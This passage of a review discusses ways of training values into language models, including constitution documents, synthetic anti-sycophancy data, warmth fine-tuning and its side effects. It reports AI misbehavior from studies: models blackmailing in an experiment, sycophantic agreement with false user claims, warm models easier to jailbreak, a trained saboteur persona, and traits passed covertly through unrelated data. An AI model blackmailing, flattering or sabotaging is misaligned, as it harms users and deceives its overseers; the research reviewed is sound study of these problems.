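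Anthropic also generates documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and trains on them before the chat data. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that such documents can change how a model generalizes from chat data. They first trained one copy of a Llama base model on documents that explained a chatbot's cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the chatbot preferred, say, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

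Identical replies can therefore teach different values, depending on what the model has already learned about them. Alpaca's supportive answers are ambiguous in the same way. In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues combined documents with example conversations and lowered misbehavior in Qwen2.5 32B from 68% to 5%. Neither kind of data alone lowered it nearly as much. Explaining the reasons behind rules also made models less likely to justify harm by misusing the rules.

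### Data written to reduce sycophancy

A specification can also be a single rule. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind wanted a model to learn that a user's opinion doesn't affect whether a claim is true. Their paper, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, describes data that can be made without a teacher model.

The synthetic data is built from labeled examples in 17 public language datasets, each turned into a claim. For instance, the film review "this movie is great," labeled positive, becomes either the true claim that its sentiment is positive or the false claim that it is not. A template adds an invented professor of linguistics who agrees or disagrees with the claim, then asks the model whether it agrees. The target answer depends only on whether the claim is true. The professor is right in some examples and wrong in others, so copying the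 professor's opinion doesn't reliably give the target answer.

The researchers removed every claim that the model got wrong when the prompt included no user opinion. If a model can't identify which claims are true, the correct answers are effectively random for it, and training may teach it only to guess when a user states an opinion. This filter was essential for a 62-billion-parameter model, which behaved erratically without it.

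The training carried over to other kinds of questions. The models matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. All but the smallest model also stopped agreeing when the user endorsed an absurd sum, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began agreeing with every wrong sum. Wei and colleagues did not test correct sums, so the larger models may simply have become more inclined to disagree.

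Earlier instruction tuning had made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often, and the new data reduced the rate by only 8.8%. The instruction tuning used mainly academic tasks, not a commercial chatbot's replies, so models can apparently become sycophantic during SFT without learning it from a preference-trained chatbot.

In August 2026, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* retested the idea on SmolLM3 3B as a baseline for another method. The researchers trained the model to answer 800 true-or-false questions correctly, both with and without a user's opinion, on subjects such as science, health and common myths. On 100 held-out questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 24% to 1%, as mentioned earlier. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose by 22 percentage points, so the model hadn't merely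 learned to give the same answer to every question. The reduction also held under a differently worded system prompt. The training used about one eightieth as much computation as the paper's own method, which doesn't need correct answers.

This is a very good result on a narrow test. The researchers did only one training run, and with 100 questions the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The held-out questions also came from the same collection as the training questions.

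Neither study shows that the effect carries over to open conversation. Wei and colleagues used one fixed format and warn that their data may not fix other forms of sycophancy. The 2026 paper includes a multi-turn test but does not report this baseline on it. In both datasets, the user's opinion comes before the model's answer, but models most often change their answers to agree with a user who has challenged an earlier answer. Flattering a user's poem or approving a bad plan is even less like answering a true-or-false question. A developer could write examples of all these cases, but would need separate conversations to check the result.

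### What else changes

Teaching a model one value can change others, and warmth is the clearest example. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and accuracy fell most when users expressed vulnerability. The warm models were also 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to an announcement of the results (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

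*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a model to rewrite existing replies as training data. The rewrites were meant to add no errors, and the instructions in an earlier version of the paper were to "preserve all factual details". But they also asked for reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating their feelings". One plausible explanation for the lower reliability is that warmth and agreement go together in the text that models learn from, so increasing one increases the other. A reader could check the rewritten replies for accuracy, find nothing wrong, and still not foresee that training on them would make a model less reliable.

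In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that training models for warmth also made them easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into ignoring their safety training. To test whether warmth itself or the dataset was at fault, they rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. They report that this reduced the vulnerability across four models. If users in the data are mostly pleasant, a model can learn to treat being warm as the same thing as going along with the user. Examples with difficult users show warmth without compliance, much as Wei and colleagues' examples with mistaken professors show that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the speaker's opinion.

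*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of side effects. The researchers tried to instill 15 values in eight models. They use "value" in the broad sense of Huang and colleagues' study of Claude, for traits such as empathy, honesty, privacy and humor, plus two undesirable ones, deception and violence. They used four existing preference datasets rather than writing new data. A model labeled the values in these datasets, and the researchers kept the pairs where only one reply expressed the target value. They marked that reply as preferred, whatever the original label, and trained with DPO.

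| Measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Related values | Creativity brought innovation, and justice brought fairness |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Rose with empathy, honesty, legality and privacy; fell with deception, violence and, most of all, creativity |
| Humanlike language | More empathy and validation with every value; the humor models sometimes claimed to have a body |
| Question answering | Math and general knowledge hardly changed; TruthfulQA fell in some models and rose in others |

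Arora and colleagues conclude that all the values made models more sycophantic, but they infer this from validating language and did not test whether the models gave in to users on factual questions. The role of the training is also doubtful. When the researchers measured humanlike language and refusals, the models also had a system prompt telling them to express the value, and this prompt increased expression of the value much more than the training did. In OLMo 2's finished model, training alone raised the average share of replies expressing the chosen value from 2.7% to 3.9%, while the prompt alone raised it to 53.8%. The side effects may therefore come mainly from prompting a model to express a value.

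Human annotators saw empathy in only 38% of the replies labeled as empathetic, possibly because they expect some empathy from any chatbot. A developer writing data to a specification would have the same difficulty checking replies for a value that chatbots already show by default.

### Real prompts with replies written to a specification

In the hybrid recipe, a developer takes the prompts $\mathcal{P}$ from a chat log instead of generating them, and a teacher writes new replies guided by the specification. Suppose a WildChat user asks for a message telling a brother that he is a fool for opposing immigration. The original chatbot might have said it had no opinion and summarized the debate. A teacher given a constitution that values candor and kindness might instead write a message that makes the user's case without the insult.

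The recipe keeps what people ask about, how they phrase it, what context they leave out and how they attempt misuse. It also keeps any personal details in the messages and the faults of the log's user base, including the overrepresentation of a few heavy users. It discards the old replies, with GPT-3.5's neutrality and refusals, and most of the later user messages that responded to those replies. The developer loses many real examples of people objecting, which would help teach a model when to keep its position. One solution is to keep the conversation up to and including a late objection and replace only the final reply, though the model then sees the old chatbot's earlier replies as context.

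No published study appears to have tested whether this recipe teaches values that generalize better than values taught with generated prompts. Ma and colleagues found that human prompts led to better chat quality. The available results on values are encouraging for generated prompts, but they don't compare them with human ones. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' generated dilemmas improved behavior in very different situations. Maiya and colleagues trained personas into models using a partly generated mixture of data, and this changed how the models answered WildChat prompts. A direct test would have the same teacher apply the same constitution to equal numbers of real and generated prompts, train one student on each set, and compare the students on new conversations with real users.

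### Objections

The most basic objection is that whoever writes the specification decides what millions of users will hear. The method is no safeguard, since Maiya and colleagues used the same process to train both their saboteur and their loving assistant. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and say that a larger group should develop future ones. They also reply that a developer can't avoid choosing values. Tens of thousands of human ratings contain values too, but nobody can tell what those values are by reading the ratings, while a list of principles is open to anyone's criticism. This is a good argument for publishing the specification, but publishing it doesn't give the public a say in its contents or show how closely the model follows it.

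The teacher's own habits may also get into the replies. Arora and colleagues criticize the warmth study on this point, because a GPT-4 model wrote its training data and may have passed on other values with the warmth. Maiya and colleagues contrast the teacher's reply with the student's. This makes the problem worse in one respect, because DPO rewards every difference between the two models, whether or not it comes from the constitution. The three students' rankings may have converged partly because they all had the same teacher. Training another student on replies the teacher wrote without a constitution would show how much of the convergence comes from the teacher.

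Developers can reduce the leakage by choosing the teacher carefully and revising its replies. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behavior they wanted to remove. But revision removes only what the reviser notices, and a teacher can pass traits to a related model through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Humans may not have written all of the specification either, since Claude's constitution lists several Claude models among its authors.

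Critics can also object that generated prompts miss situations that real people bring. A model asked to write user prompts will tend to describe common problems clearly, and may never produce the confused or half-finished messages that are frequent in chat logs. Developers can mix in real prompts, but logs have gaps too. Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude 4's blackmail largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. When a chatbot gains a new ability, there are no logs of people using it yet, so developers have to invent the first examples.
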